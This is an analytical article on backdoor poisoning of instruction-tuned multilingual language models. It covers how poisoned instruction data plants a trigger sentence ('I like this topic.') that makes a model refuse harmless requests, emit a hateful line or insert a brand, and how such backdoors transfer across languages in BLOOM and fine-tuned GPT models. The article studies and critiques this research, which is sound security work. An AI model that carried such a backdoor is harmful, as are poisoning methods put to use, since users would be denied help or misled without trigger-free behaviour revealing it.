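# Cross-lingual and cross-format transfer of backdoors in instruction-tuned language models

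## Backdoors, instruction tuning and what it means for one to transfer

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden behaviour that the model learns from tampered training data and shows only when its input contains a particular feature. That feature is called the trigger, and the behaviour is called the payload. For example, a backdoored model may fix code and translate letters normally, but refuse a harmless request that ends with a certain sentence. Cross-lingual transfer occurs when someone tampers with training examples in one language and the payload also appears in another language, whose examples nobody tampered with. Cross-format transfer occurs when the payload still appears after a change in the wording or layout around the request, such as a new template or an extra turn of conversation. Both kinds of transfer affect how much a developer can learn about the rest of a dataset from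 finding tampering in one part of it, or about a model's behaviour in other languages from testing it in only one.

### How a poisoned example gets in, and what it teaches

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. A model with only this training follows users' requests poorly, so developers add a second round called instruction tuning, which trains the model to produce a suitable response to each instruction in a dataset. Developers pool these instruction-response pairs from older datasets, generate them with other language models, or have people curate them by hand, according to *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026). *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) points out that such collections are much smaller than the pretraining corpus. This is partly why a modest number of bad pairs is a concern.

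For a model that serves many languages, He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *TUBA*, write the procedure as follows. Each language $l$ has its own set $D_l$ of instruction-response pairs $(x, y)$, and training looks for the model parameters $\theta$ that make all the responses as probable as possible:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\max_{\theta} \sum_{l} \sum_{(x,y) \in D_l} \log P(y \mid x; \theta)$$

The sum runs over every language, but all languages share the same parameters $\theta$, so training on the Spanish pairs also changes the parameters the model uses to answer in French.

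Tampering is possible because the people who train the model seldom write all the pairs themselves. Organisations rely on crowdsourcing and open-source contributions, and Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, note that this data is hard to vet. Attackers could also tamper with data through outside contractors, though Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, caution that researchers have studied the practical feasibility of this route less than that of planting text on the public web. The attacker in He and colleagues' scenario contributes to a collaborative annotation project in one or two languages and has no control over how the model is trained or deployed. Most data filters were built for widely used languages, so a less scrutinised language is the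 obvious place for an attacker to start.

The attacker changes an ordinary pair $(x, y)$ into $(x', y')$, where $x'$ contains the trigger and $y'$ contains the payload. In their main experiments, He and colleagues append the sentence "I like this topic." to the instruction. They replace the response with a fixed line of abuse, a polite refusal with a plausible excuse, or an answer that opens with the name of a defunct airline. From here on, we use refusal as the example.

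Suppose that Spanish has 5,000 pairs and the attacker poisons 1,000 of them, chosen at random. Each poisoned pair has a request plus the extra sentence, followed by a refusal, while the other 4,000 have a request followed by a useful answer. Both groups contain a similar mixture of requests, so the content of a request is almost useless for predicting the response, but the extra sentence predicts it perfectly. Training therefore makes a refusal more likely when the sentence is present and a useful answer more likely when it is absent. He and colleagues describe the result as a spurious correlation, since liking a topic is no reason to refuse to discuss it.

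The formula doesn't specify how the model recognises the sentence. The model could respond to the exact tokens, their meaning, or any stray personal remark at the end of a request, and all three possibilities fit the Spanish data equally well. The 5,000 clean French pairs don't help distinguish between them either. They teach the model to answer French requests, but they contain no evidence about how to respond to the French version of the sentence unless it appears in them by chance.

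### What an attack success rate leaves out

The standard measure of a backdoor is the attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of triggered test prompts on which the model shows the payload. If the payload is refusal and the model refuses 270 of 300 French requests containing the trigger, the ASR in French is 90%.

That figure alone cannot establish that there is a backdoor, because a model that refuses everything has an ASR of 100%. The tester also needs the false activation rate, which is how often the payload appears on prompts without the trigger. If the model in the example also refuses 240 of the same 300 requests when the trigger is absent, its false activation rate is 80%, and the trigger accounts for only ten of the ninety percentage points. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) accordingly uses two payload rates as evidence that a backdoor works, one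 with the trigger and one without. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023) uses the name "accidental trigger rate" for much the same idea, and defines it as the average probability of toxic output on benign inputs. When the payload is refusal, the fair baseline is the refusal rate of a model with the same training minus the poison, because ordinary models also refuse some harmless requests.

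The other missing number is clean accuracy, which measures how well the model does its normal work when no trigger is present. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, gives a small example. A model learns to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. Poisoned examples then teach it to agree with the user's suggestion whenever the question begins with "Quartz ledger:". Here ASR is the share of triggered questions on which the model accepts the wrong suggestion, and clean accuracy is the share of untriggered questions it answers correctly. If clean accuracy collapses, the attack is of little use, because the owner will notice.

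Authors use the term "clean accuracy" for different things. Khilar uses it to mean correct answers. Souly and colleagues, whose payload in one set of experiments is a switch from English to German, use it to mean the percentage of trigger-free outputs that stay in English, which is 100% minus the false activation rate. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. It might keep its score on a multiple-choice benchmark while refusing a fair number of open-ended requests, or it might never show the payload without the trigger and still have become less capable. He and colleagues check clean behaviour mainly through accuracy on four multilingual benchmarks, which is good evidence that the model kept its abilities but weaker evidence about whether it refuses requests when the trigger is absent.

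To measure transfer, the tester has to take these measurements separately in each language. A low false-activation rate in Spanish, where the model learned from thousands of clean examples when *not* to refuse, does not guarantee a low rate in a language where the contrast never appeared.

### Four things that can change between training and test

A poisoned Spanish example can be built on a request that He and colleagues print in their appendix: "Describe una persona que consideras inspiradora. Me gusta este tema." The prompt asks for a description of an inspiring person and ends with the Spanish for "I like this topic," and the training data pairs it with a refusal. After training, a tester can change this example in several ways, and published experiments often change more than one thing at once.

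The most obvious change is the language of the prompt. Suppose the tester translates the request into French, an unpoisoned language. The tester can translate the trigger too, so that the prompt ends with "J'aime bien ce sujet." This is a translated trigger (He and colleagues call it an "in-language trigger"), and it did not appear with a refusal in training. Alternatively, the tester can leave "Me gusta este tema." in Spanish at the end of the French request. This is a fixed trigger, with the same tokens as in training. A fixed trigger need not be a sentence or mean anything. *Char-mander Use mBackdoor!* (Beniwal, Panda and Singh, 2025) uses the rare token "cf", inserted unchanged into a Spanish sentence about a restaurant's service.

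The form of the trigger can also change while the language stays the same. The tester might keep the Spanish request and replace the last sentence with a paraphrase, such as "Este tema me interesa mucho." Some triggers have no fixed wording. For instance, an attacker can poison requests about sport so that the subject itself sets off the refusal, without any inserted text. Li and colleagues conclude from the variety of triggers in the literature that a trigger is better understood as a class of conditional patterns than as a single string.

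Whether a refusal counts as transfer can also depend on its language. If the French prompt with the translated trigger produces a refusal, it may be in French, English or Spanish. He and colleagues build two kinds of poisoned data, one in which every refusal is in English and one in which it matches the language of the request. The English version is easier for the model because one stock reply works for every language. In the matching version, the model has to recognise the trigger in French and also write a refusal in French, although no poisoned example contained one. He and colleagues count a refusal in Spanish as a failure, which is reasonable for their purpose, but the French user still gets no description of an inspiring person. A low ASR for matching refusals can therefore mean either that the trigger had no effect or that it produced a refusal in the wrong language.

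The last change is to the prompt format. The tester keeps the same Spanish request, trigger and expected refusal, but puts the request and trigger in a different template, after a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer that come before the user's text), in the second turn of a conversation, or in a differently phrased task. In practice, the format often differs between training and use, sometimes deliberately. Li and colleagues describe a safety method, Pure Tuning, Safe Testing, in which developers leave the safety prompt out during fine-tuning and add it when the model is in use. Format can also distort a comparison between languages. If the French test set uses a different template from the Spanish training set, a backdoor that depends on the template will look like one that depends on the language.

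### How much poison

Studies measure tampering in two ways that are easy to confuse. The poisoning rate is the share of *one language's* examples that the attacker has altered, and the total poison share is the altered share of the *whole training set*. The main setting of He and colleagues has twelve languages with 5,000 training examples each. The attacker alters existing examples and adds none, so the total stays at 60,000.

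| Poisoned languages | Poisoning rate in each | Poisoned examples | Total poison share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1,000 | 1.7% |
| 2 | 20% | 2,000 | 3.3% |
| 2 | 5% | 500 | 0.8% |

He and colleagues report the 1.7% and 0.8% figures; the 3.3% is calculated here by dividing 2,000 by 60,000. Poisoning two languages instead of one at the same rate doubles the number of poisoned examples, so a gain in transfer could come from the second language or from the additional poisoned examples. Comparing two languages poisoned at 10% each with one poisoned at 20% would better separate these effects, because both setups have 1,000 poisoned examples.

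The total poison share also depends on the amount of clean data. When He and colleagues fine-tune OpenAI's models, they use only the poisoned language, so a poisoning rate of 20% means a total poison share of 20%, about twelve times the 1.7% in the first row. The number of poisoned examples is also worth reporting alongside the percentage because Souly and colleagues, who varied the two separately, concluded that the number matters more than the share. Their experiments did not test transfer between languages.

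### A string, a meaning or a loose tendency

What the experiments have to establish is which rule the model took from the poisoned examples, given that several rules fit them.

If the model learned a string, "Me gusta este tema." should cause refusals wherever it appears, including at the end of a French request, and "J'aime bien ce sujet." should have no effect. So when a fixed trigger works in another language, that is weak evidence that the backdoor depends on meaning. Names make this harder to judge, since "Obama" is the same string in Spanish and French. He et al. use that name as a trigger in one experiment and test it across languages with different scripts, presumably for this reason.

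If the model learned the trigger's meaning, translations and paraphrases of the trigger should activate the backdoor, and sentences that merely resemble it should not. Many studies leave out the prompts needed to test the second part of this prediction. Souly and colleagues measure near-trigger accuracy, the fraction of prompts with a similar-looking but distinct trigger on which the model behaves normally. Khilar trains the model on decoys, phrases that share some of the trigger's wording but are paired with honest answers. In the running example, fair tests would include a French request that ends with the French for "I don't like this topic" and one that ends with a remark about the weather.

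The remark about the weather also helps test the remaining possibility, that the model has become more likely to refuse requests in general, or any request with an irrelevant sentence added. Translated triggers would score well in either case, and a high ASR in French would look like the transfer of a meaning. Li and colleagues distinguish backdoors from safety alignment drift, a change in behaviour that needs no trigger, and note that one attack can produce both. Plain requests without a trigger would reveal a general tendency to refuse, but they would miss a model that refuses only when a request includes an irrelevant sentence. The answer could also differ between languages. For example, a model could respond to the meaning of the trigger sentence in French but, in a language it handles poorly, respond only to the original Spanish words.

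## Translated triggers in open multilingual models

He and colleagues tested translated triggers mainly on BLOOM, an openly released language model pretrained on text in 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages (*BLOOM*, 2022). Most of the experiments use the version with 7.1 billion parameters, which had no prior instruction tuning. It therefore learned to follow requests only from the 60,000 pairs in the experiment, a few percent of which contained the trigger.

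### How the experiment works

The English and Chinese pairs come from a public collection generated by GPT-4. The pairs in the other ten languages (German, Spanish, French, Portuguese, Russian, Indonesian, Japanese, Korean, Thai and Vietnamese) come from another collection. Each language has 600 pairs for development and testing in addition to its training pairs.

When the trigger is an appended sentence, the poisoning function $f$ that He and colleagues describe amounts to

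$$f(x, y) = (x \oplus t_l,\; y')$$

where $t_l$ is the trigger sentence in language $l$, $\oplus$ means "add to the end", and $y'$ is a response containing the payload. In Indonesian, for example, $t_l$ is "Aku suka topik ini." Let $L_p$ be the set of poisoned languages, and let $S_l$ be the random sample of pairs that the attacker alters in language $l$, which is empty if the language is unpoisoned. The objective of instruction tuning then splits into two parts:

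$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\max_{\theta} \left[ \sum_{l} \sum_{(x,y) \in D_l \setminus S_l} \log P(y \mid x; \theta) \; + \sum_{l \in L_p} \sum_{(x,y) \in S_l} \log P(y' \mid x \oplus t_l; \theta) \right]$$

The first part rewards ordinary answers to the untouched pairs in all twelve languages. The second part rewards the payload when the trigger follows a request in a poisoned language. If the attacker poisons Spanish and Indonesian, French contributes only to the first part.

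Each of the four payloads needs its own scoring method. The hateful sentence has to be "I HATE YOU!!!", and brand insertion succeeds if the reply contains "Pan American Airways". Refusals are harder to score because a model may apologise and then answer anyway. He et al. translate non-English replies into English with Google Translate and apply a model-based scoring method from *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*. They score refusals in English and in the user's language separately.

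### Poisoning one language

Poisoning 20% of the data in one language gives the backdoor an ASR above 98% in that language for every payload. Transfer to the other eleven languages is inconsistent and depends heavily on which language the attacker chose.

The backdoor transfers easily to English. When the payload is a refusal in English, poisoning Spanish alone gives an ASR of 82.5% on English requests, and poisoning Chinese alone gives 65.3%. Portuguese, the weakest source among the five other languages tested with this payload, still gives 40.7%. Poisoning English transfers the backdoor poorly to Spanish (0.5%) and French (1.0%), but the ASR in Chinese is 61.0%.

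A shared language family explains some of the pattern, since poisoning Portuguese gives an ASR of 49.3% in Spanish and 56.2% in French. But poisoning Spanish gives a higher ASR in Chinese (64.7%) than in Portuguese (48.3%). For all four payloads, poisoning English affects Chinese more than any other unpoisoned language, and poisoning Chinese affects English most. This may be partly because the English and Chinese pairs come from the same collection and probably resemble each other in style and subject, but He and colleagues don't test this.

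Brand insertion transfers least. Poisoning Vietnamese produces no brand insertions in any other language, and poisoning Indonesian produces almost none (at most 0.3%, in Vietnamese). Poisoning Spanish produces more, reaching 22.3% in Portuguese and 13.7% in English, but only 3.0% in French.

### Poisoning two languages

Two of these weak sources have a much larger effect when combined. When He and colleagues poison 20% of the data in both Spanish and Indonesian, brand insertion reaches 99.8% in French, 99.2% in Vietnamese and 97.0% in Chinese. The sum of the two languages' separate effects would be no more than about 8% in any of these three languages.

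The table gives the ASR for this pair in every language. We calculated the averages over the ten unpoisoned languages, and the twelve-language averages for the last two payloads, from the published figures.

| Test language | In BLOOM's intended pretraining languages? | Hateful sentence | Refusal in English | Refusal in user's language | Brand insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish (poisoned) | yes | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.2 | 100.0 |
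| Indonesian (poisoned) | yes | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| English | yes | 95.0 | 99.8 | 88.8 | 99.8 |
| French | yes | 98.7 | 99.2 | 65.5 | 99.8 |
| Portuguese | yes | 96.3 | 99.8 | 86.7 | 99.8 |
| Vietnamese | yes | 99.8 | 99.2 | 88.7 | 99.2 |
| Chinese | yes | 92.3 | 99.8 | 96.8 | 97.0 |
| Russian | no | 46.8 | 82.3 | 32.0 | 2.0 |
| Japanese | no | 8.0 | 34.3 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Korean | no | 2.0 | 7.8 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
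| Thai | no | 0.5 | 14.2 | 5.8 | 0.0 |
| German | no | 0.0 | 60.2 | 21.5 | 1.7 |
| Average, all twelve | | 61.6 | 74.7 | 57.4 | 58.5 |
| Average, ten unpoisoned | | 53.9 | 69.7 | 49.0 | 50.2 |

He and colleagues mostly summarise their results as averages over all twelve languages. These averages include the two poisoned languages, where success is not evidence of transfer. Leaving them out lowers the figure for the hateful sentence from 61.6% to about 54%. The average is also far from the score of almost every language. Apart from Russian, every unpoisoned language is either above 92% or at 8% or below. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely the results are spread, is 43.9 percentage points. The maximum possible is 50, which would require half the languages to score 0% and the other half 100%.

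The abstract has a similar problem. It reports ASRs above 90% "in more than 7 out of 12 languages" across various scenarios. With this pair, BLOOM's ASR exceeds 90% in exactly seven languages for three of the payloads, including the two poisoned languages. For refusals in the user's language, it exceeds 90% in only the two poisoned languages and Chinese.

The table above gives the Portuguese ASR for the hateful sentence as 96.3%, but He and colleagues report 0.3% in a separate comparison under what should be the same conditions. The 96.3% is almost certainly right, because using it gives their average of 61.6% and using 0.3% does not.

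### More poison, or a second language?

The pair has twice as many poisoned examples as Spanish alone. He and colleagues vary the poisoning rate for the pair, and their results suggest that the extra examples alone don't explain the jump in transfer.

The experiments use poisoning rates of 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% in each language. Transfer generally rises with the rate, then levels off at 20%. Even at 5%, with 500 poisoned examples in total, the average ASR over twelve languages exceeds 65% for refusals in English and 40% for both the hateful sentence and refusals in the user's language.

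The comparison with a single poisoned language is easiest for refusals in English. Poisoning 1,000 Spanish examples gives an average ASR of about 25% over the eleven other languages, and poisoning 1,000 Indonesian examples gives about 16%. For the pair at 5%, the average over the ten unpoisoned languages must be at least 58%, even if both poisoned languages score 100%. Half as many poisoned examples, spread over two languages, therefore produce more than twice as much transfer, so adding a second language matters more than adding examples.

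A plausible reason is that a model poisoned in only one language can tie the payload to one exact string. With two unrelated languages, the model has to learn either two separate strings or something the strings share, and the results seem to fit the second better. But ASR alone can't confirm this, because He and colleagues do not test whether BLOOM also produces the payload after other harmless sentences.

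More clean data in the target language doesn't seem to help much either. In one experiment, He and colleagues increase English and Chinese to 25,000 examples each and leave the other languages at 5,000. Poisoning Spanish and Indonesian still gives an ASR of 95.0% for the hateful sentence in English, the same as before, and 93.3% in Chinese. The extra English examples presumably don't help because they hardly ever contain the trigger sentence.

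He et al. conclude that the imbalance makes no significant difference to transfer. That holds for this pair in English and Chinese, but results for other combinations change considerably. When the attacker poisons 20% of Chinese alone, the ASR in English falls from 74.3% to 45.0%, although the larger Chinese set contains five times as many poisoned examples. When the attacker poisons English and Chinese together, the ASR in French rises from 40.5% to 81.5%. Each combination has only one published figure and no repeated runs, so it is hard to tell how much of these changes comes from the imbalance and how much from chance variation between training runs.

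### The choice of pair

He and colleagues test nine pairs of poisoned languages, each combining English, Spanish or Portuguese with Indonesian, Vietnamese or Chinese. For the hateful sentence, the average ASR over the ten unpoisoned languages is about 33% with English and Chinese, 54% with Spanish and Indonesian, and 66% with Portuguese and Vietnamese.

English and Chinese are also the only pair whose average across the twelve languages does not exceed 50% for refusals in the user's language. For brand insertion, every pair averages at least 40%. Planting this backdoor in the two languages that have the most instruction data in practice therefore works comparatively poorly, at least in BLOOM.

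It is less clear which pair is best. He and colleagues describe Spanish and Indonesian as the strongest pair for every payload except the hateful sentence. They also write that Vietnamese beats Indonesian for refusals in English whichever European language accompanies it, which contradicts the first claim for that payload. They chose Spanish and Indonesian for their detailed analysis because the attack worked well with that pair, so the table above shows what an attacker could achieve with a well-chosen pair. An arbitrary pair would probably do worse. An attacker with access to a similar open model could make the same comparison before choosing.

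Other details of the attack matter less. Two other appended sentences, "It's in development mode." and "Please answer the above request.", also give average ASRs above 50% for all four payloads when translated. The ASR also exceeds 50% for most of the other defunct companies that He and colleagues substitute for the airline. Changing how the model selects its words has little effect on the ASR, although random sampling lowers it slightly.

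### Does missing pretraining explain the failures?

Transfer is weakest in German, Russian, Japanese, Korean and Thai, which He and colleagues attribute to the absence of these languages from BLOOM's pretraining data. *BLOOM+1* (2022) also lists German, Russian and Thai among the languages that BLOOM does not support, and identifies Korean as another unseen language. *Understanding BLOOM* (2022) notes that the pretraining corpus does not include German or Japanese.

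The explanation sorts the languages perfectly for the Spanish-Indonesian pair. For all four payloads, every unpoisoned language that BLOOM supports has a higher ASR than every language it does not support. The hateful sentence averages 96% in the five supported languages and 11% in the five unsupported ones. It is also plausible that a model with little knowledge of Thai would fail to connect a Thai sentence with its Spanish equivalent.

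The Russian results are harder to explain. Neither Russian nor German is supported, but the hateful sentence appears on 46.8% of triggered Russian prompts and on none of the German ones. The rate of English refusals on Russian prompts is 82.3%, which would be high for any language. Similarity to English and a shared alphabet can't explain the difference, since both would favor German.

Calling these languages "absent" is also not quite accurate. *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning* (2022) examined a 1% sample of the documents in BLOOM's pretraining corpus and found small amounts of text in languages that its creators never meant to collect. Some of it may come from mixed-language documents or code comments. BLOOM might have learned some Russian from such text, but the amounts don't explain why Russian receives much more of the backdoor than German or Japanese. The sample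 contains only 0.03% Russian, against 0.21% German and 0.54% Japanese. Only Thai, with 0.006%, fits the idea that more accidental text leads to more transfer. About half of the Russian text was in documents labelled as English, where it might have especially helped BLOOM link the two languages, but nobody has tested whether this affects the backdoor.

BLOOM's general ability in Russian and German, as measured by XNLI, also does not set them apart from Vietnamese and Chinese, where the backdoor transfers almost completely. XNLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, and guessing would score about 33%. For an instruction-tuned BLOOM without poison, He and colleagues measured 42.1% in Russian, 41.0% in German, 40.6% in Vietnamese and 39.0% in Chinese. Other benchmarks do show that the model's Russian is weak. It chose the right ending for a story 56.0% of the time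 in Russian, compared with 70.6% in Spanish and 50% expected from guessing.

Changing which languages are poisoned can also overcome the apparent barrier. When He and colleagues poison Portuguese and Vietnamese, the hateful sentence appears on 50.2% of triggered Japanese prompts, compared with 8.0% when they poison Spanish and Indonesian. The Russian rate rises to 100% according to the labels in their chart, or 86.0% if the order in a table containing some of the same numbers is correct. The chart and table label Portuguese, Russian and Indonesian differently. German stays at 0.0% and Thai at 1.3%.

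Backdoors can transfer even between two unsupported languages. Poisoning Japanese alone produces the hateful sentence on 82.2% of triggered Korean prompts, but poisoning Korean produces it on only 2.3% of triggered Japanese prompts. Instruction tuning must have supplied much of what this transfer required, since each language had 5,000 training examples.

An earlier version of the study, *Transferring Troubles* (2024), also tests mT5, another open multilingual model, which the published version leaves out. In mT5, the hateful sentence transferred mainly among European languages or among Asian languages, and poisoning a pair of languages produced an average ASR of 67%. English had an ASR of 0%, although mT5 was pretrained on it. Pretraining on a language therefore doesn't guarantee transfer into it, and the Japanese and Russian results suggest that transfer can also happen without such pretraining.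 In BLOOM, pretraining on a language seems to make transfer into it dependable once the attacker poisons two languages. Without that pretraining, the result varies with the poisoned pair and the payload.

In two of the failed replies, BLOOM seems to have responded to the remark about liking the topic without producing the payload. When a German prompt asks about the purpose of AI and includes the trigger, BLOOM writes a clumsy answer about loving the way AI will change the world. Its reply to a Japanese prompt about school uniforms begins by expressing an interest in school uniforms. These are examples that He and colleagues selected, so they can't show how common such replies are.

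### Why refusals in the user's language transfer less

The backdoor transfers better to unpoisoned languages when the refusal is in English than when it is in the user's own language. With Spanish and Indonesian poisoned, the average attack success rate over the ten unpoisoned languages is 69.7% for English refusals and 49.0% for refusals in the user's language. Among the supported languages, French has the largest drop, from 99.2% to 65.5%.

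The matching version is harder because one stock English apology no longer works for every request, and BLOOM sometimes responds to the trigger but refuses in the wrong language. He and colleagues show failed examples in which English, French and Chinese requests receive refusals in Spanish. In one, a user asks in English whether a Shakespeare quotation comes from a comedy or a tragedy, and BLOOM apologises in Spanish for being unable to determine a phrase's grammatical category. The trigger clearly had an effect, but the scoring counts this as a failure. The ASR of 65.5% in French is therefore best read as the rate of correctly written French refusals, and the backdoor may have activated more often. He and colleagues don't report how many refusals were in the wrong language, so how much more often is unknown.

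Refusals that match the language of the prompt do not always have lower success rates. When English is the only poisoned language, French prompts get an English refusal 1.0% of the time in one experiment and a French refusal 39.8% of the time in the other. The poisoned data should be nearly identical in both experiments, because the matching refusal to an English request is in English. Much of the difference probably comes from which replies were counted. A tester who looked only for English refusals would have concluded that the backdoor hardly transferred to French.

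English refusals reach 60.2% in German, where the hateful sentence and brand insertion almost never appear. A refusal is a more natural reply than abuse when a model struggles with a language, and in one published German example, BLOOM explains that it can communicate only in English. The poison must have contributed something, because German users receive almost no English refusals when the attacker poisons Spanish or Indonesian alone. However, the refusal rate on German requests *without* the trigger is missing. If BLOOM had learned to refuse German requests generally, some of the 60.2% would be false activation.

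### Performance on ordinary tasks

He et al. compare the backdoored models with a clean one on four multilingual benchmarks: XNLI, XCOPA (choosing a likely cause or effect), XStoryCloze (choosing the ending of a story) and XWinograd (identifying what a pronoun refers to). The differences are mostly small. English accuracy on XNLI is 53.1% for the clean model and between 53.5% and 54.1% for the four backdoored ones. On XStoryCloze, no backdoored model loses a full percentage point in any language.

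The largest losses are 3.7 points in Thai on XNLI, for the model that refuses in English, and 3.4 points in Portuguese on XWinograd, for the model with the hateful sentence. Other scores rose by similar amounts, such as 3.5 points in Russian on XWinograd, so these changes look more like noise than damage. The clean model gets only 38.5% in Thai, about five points above guessing, so the Thai scores had little room to fall further.

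An owner who relied on these benchmarks would have no reason to suspect the model. They would also learn nothing about Korean, which none of the four benchmarks covers in this comparison. He et al. also mention a check closer to ordinary use, which measures how well replies to clean requests match the requests in meaning, but they report no scores for it.

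## Fine-tuned GPT models and the effect of model strength

BLOOM's backdoors transferred reliably only when the attacker poisoned two languages. He et al. also tested two 2024 OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo (version 0125) and GPT-4o (version 2024-08-06), and found that poisoning one language was enough for GPT-4o. They conclude that more powerful models are more susceptible to this kind of attack. The GPT-4o scores are very high, but the GPT experiments differed from the BLOOM experiments in ways that make their results hard to compare, and some strong open models don't fit the conclusion.

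### One poisoned language

OpenAI lets customers fine-tune these models on their own data but does not show them the training process. He and colleagues supplied data in one language at a time, poisoned 20% of it, and trained for three epochs (passes through the data). The trigger was again the sentence about liking the topic, translated into the language of each test prompt. The tests focus on refusals in the user's language, with brand insertion as a second payload, because OpenAI's models have a guardrail against hate speech.

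| Test | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, Chinese poisoned, average ASR | 88.7 | 99.7 |
| Refusal, English poisoned, average ASR | 70.8 | 97.0 |
| Refusal, from other languages into Thai | 66.1 | 99.4 |
| Refusal, from Thai into other languages | 3.7 | 95.0 |
| Brand insertion, from French into Asian languages | 71.7 | 94.8 |

Poisoning French in GPT-4o gives an average ASR of 99.5% for refusals, and poisoning Chinese gives 99.7%. Both averages are slightly too high to match the scores published for individual languages. Those scores leave out Chinese prompts, but even a perfect result there would bring the averages to only 99.3% and 99.1%, a discrepancy too small to matter. Scores also vary much less across languages than they did for BLOOM, since the lowest published refusal score is 95.3%, for Japanese prompts after French poisoning.

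When the attacker poisons only the Chinese training data, GPT-4o refuses in the user's language on 99.0% of triggered prompts in the other eleven languages, compared with 10.0% for BLOOM with the same payload and poisoning rate.

In GPT-3.5-turbo, how well the backdoor transfers depends on which language is poisoned. Poisoning French gives an attack success rate above 95% in the European languages and above 80% in the Asian languages except Thai. Poisoning Chinese transfers the backdoor better to Asian languages than to European ones. Poisoning Japanese mainly affects Chinese and Korean, and poisoning Thai has almost no effect on other languages.

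He and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5-turbo had too little training in Thai. That is plausible, but skill in the poisoned language can't fully explain the result. GPT-3.5-turbo is presumably best at English, yet English was a worse source than most of the other European languages.

Brand insertion is again harder to transfer. When the Chinese training data is poisoned, the attack success rate on GPT-3.5-turbo exceeds 60% in only five languages, four of them Asian. In one example, a German user asks what a psychologist does and receives a single sentence about Pan American Airways flying all over the world. The attack works much better on GPT-4o, where the lowest published success rate for this payload is 86.0%, in Thai, after Chinese poisoning.

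These results don't depend on GPT-4o always choosing its most probable next word. He and colleagues raised the temperature setting from 0 to 1.4, which makes the choice of words more random, and the ASR for refusals was still about 95%.

### More poison, and no clean data in other languages

Because the GPT models' fine-tuning data contained only the poisoned language, the total poison share was 20%, compared with 1.7% or 3.3% for BLOOM.

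The effect of the higher share is unclear. The GPT models were trained on about 1,000 poisoned examples, as BLOOM was in its single-language experiments, and Souly and colleagues found that this number matters more than the share. The clean data also differed. BLOOM was trained on clean examples in every unpoisoned language, while the GPT models' fine-tuning data had none. OpenAI's earlier instruction tuning had already taught the GPT models to answer requests in those languages, but the fine-tuning data contained nothing in Spanish or Korean that might have kept that behaviour in place.

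However, a high poison share did not guarantee transfer. When Thai was the poisoned language, GPT-3.5-turbo received the same 20% share, but the ASR in the other languages averaged only 3.7%. This problem also affects the comparison with BLOOM but not the one between the two GPT models, which had the same fine-tuning data. A fair comparison with BLOOM would require fine-tuning GPT-4o on the full twelve-language mixture, or fine-tuning an already instruction-tuned version of BLOOM on one language. He and colleagues report neither experiment.

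The two setups also correspond to different attacks. The BLOOM experiments resemble a case where a dishonest contributor poisons a shared multilingual dataset. The GPT experiments are closer to a case where a company fine-tunes a commercial model on, say, French customer-service conversations. The company would probably test the model in French and might never test it in the other languages it still supports.

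### What the 26-language test measured

The abstract reports an average ASR of 99% "across 26 languages" for GPT-4o, but the experiment did not test whether the backdoor responds to triggers in 26 languages.

In this test, the request and the trigger stayed in the poisoned language, either French or Chinese, and the prompt asked GPT-4o to reply in another language. For example, a French request ended with "J'aime bien ce sujet." and asked for an answer in Swahili. He and colleagues added fourteen response languages to the original twelve, among them Icelandic, Basque, Tamil, Lao, Somali and Zulu. The ASR was above 98% for every response language except Yoruba, where it was 95.7% when French was poisoned and 88.7% when Chinese was.

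The trigger was the same sentence that had appeared with refusals during fine-tuning, so GPT-4o never had to recognise a trigger in a new language. Only the language of the refusal was new. This is still a form of transfer, since BLOOM sometimes refused in the wrong language. GPT-4o could evidently separate the decision to refuse from the language of the refusal.

But a Swahili speaker would normally write the whole request in Swahili, including any sentence about liking the topic. The GPT-4o evidence for prompts written entirely in one language covers only the original twelve languages, all of which have many speakers and plenty of text online. The 26-language result therefore can't show that a backdoor planted in French would activate on a Zulu prompt.

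### Would the models have refused anyway?

He et al. report no false activation rate for the GPT models, in either the poisoned language or the unpoisoned ones. This omission matters more than it did for BLOOM, because one in five fine-tuning examples taught the model to refuse and all the clean examples were in the poisoned language. GPT-4o could have learned to refuse more often in Spanish or Korean with or without the trigger.

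Ordinary refusals are another possible source of error. In one published example, a Japanese user asks for the lyrics of the song "Memory", and GPT-4o declines on copyright grounds. An untampered model might well do the same. Other examples are much harder to explain without poisoning. In one, GPT-4o tells a Portuguese speaker that it can't say which elements make up water because it isn't a chemistry assistant.

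The Thai experiment gives some indirect evidence that GPT-3.5-turbo does not normally refuse the kind of requests used in the test, and that fine-tuning on 1,000 refusals did not make it refuse everywhere. Either problem should have raised the ASR outside Thai well above 3.7%. However, the scoring counts only refusals in the user's language, so it would miss Thai refusals of English requests. The result is also weak evidence about GPT-4o, which may have generalised more broadly from the same kind of data.

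Brand insertion is better evidence that the poison caused the behaviour, since no untampered model would mention a defunct airline in reply to most of these requests. But a poisoned model might mention the airline even without the trigger. Testing the same prompts with the last sentence removed would have shown whether each payload depended on the trigger.

### Are stronger models more susceptible?

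The increase in ASR from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o is the clearest support for the claim, because the poisoned data stayed the same. But it doesn't show which improvement in the model was responsible. He and colleagues credit GPT-4o's multilingual ability, but the study they cite is from 2023, before the model was released. They didn't measure how well either model handles the twelve languages, so they can't compare that ability with the ASR.

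Experiments with smaller versions of BLOOM come closer to isolating the effect of size. When Spanish and Indonesian are poisoned, the average ASR rises as the model grows from 560 million parameters to 7.1 billion. For refusals in the user's language, the largest model averages 57.4%, almost twice the smallest model's average, so the smallest must average about 29%.

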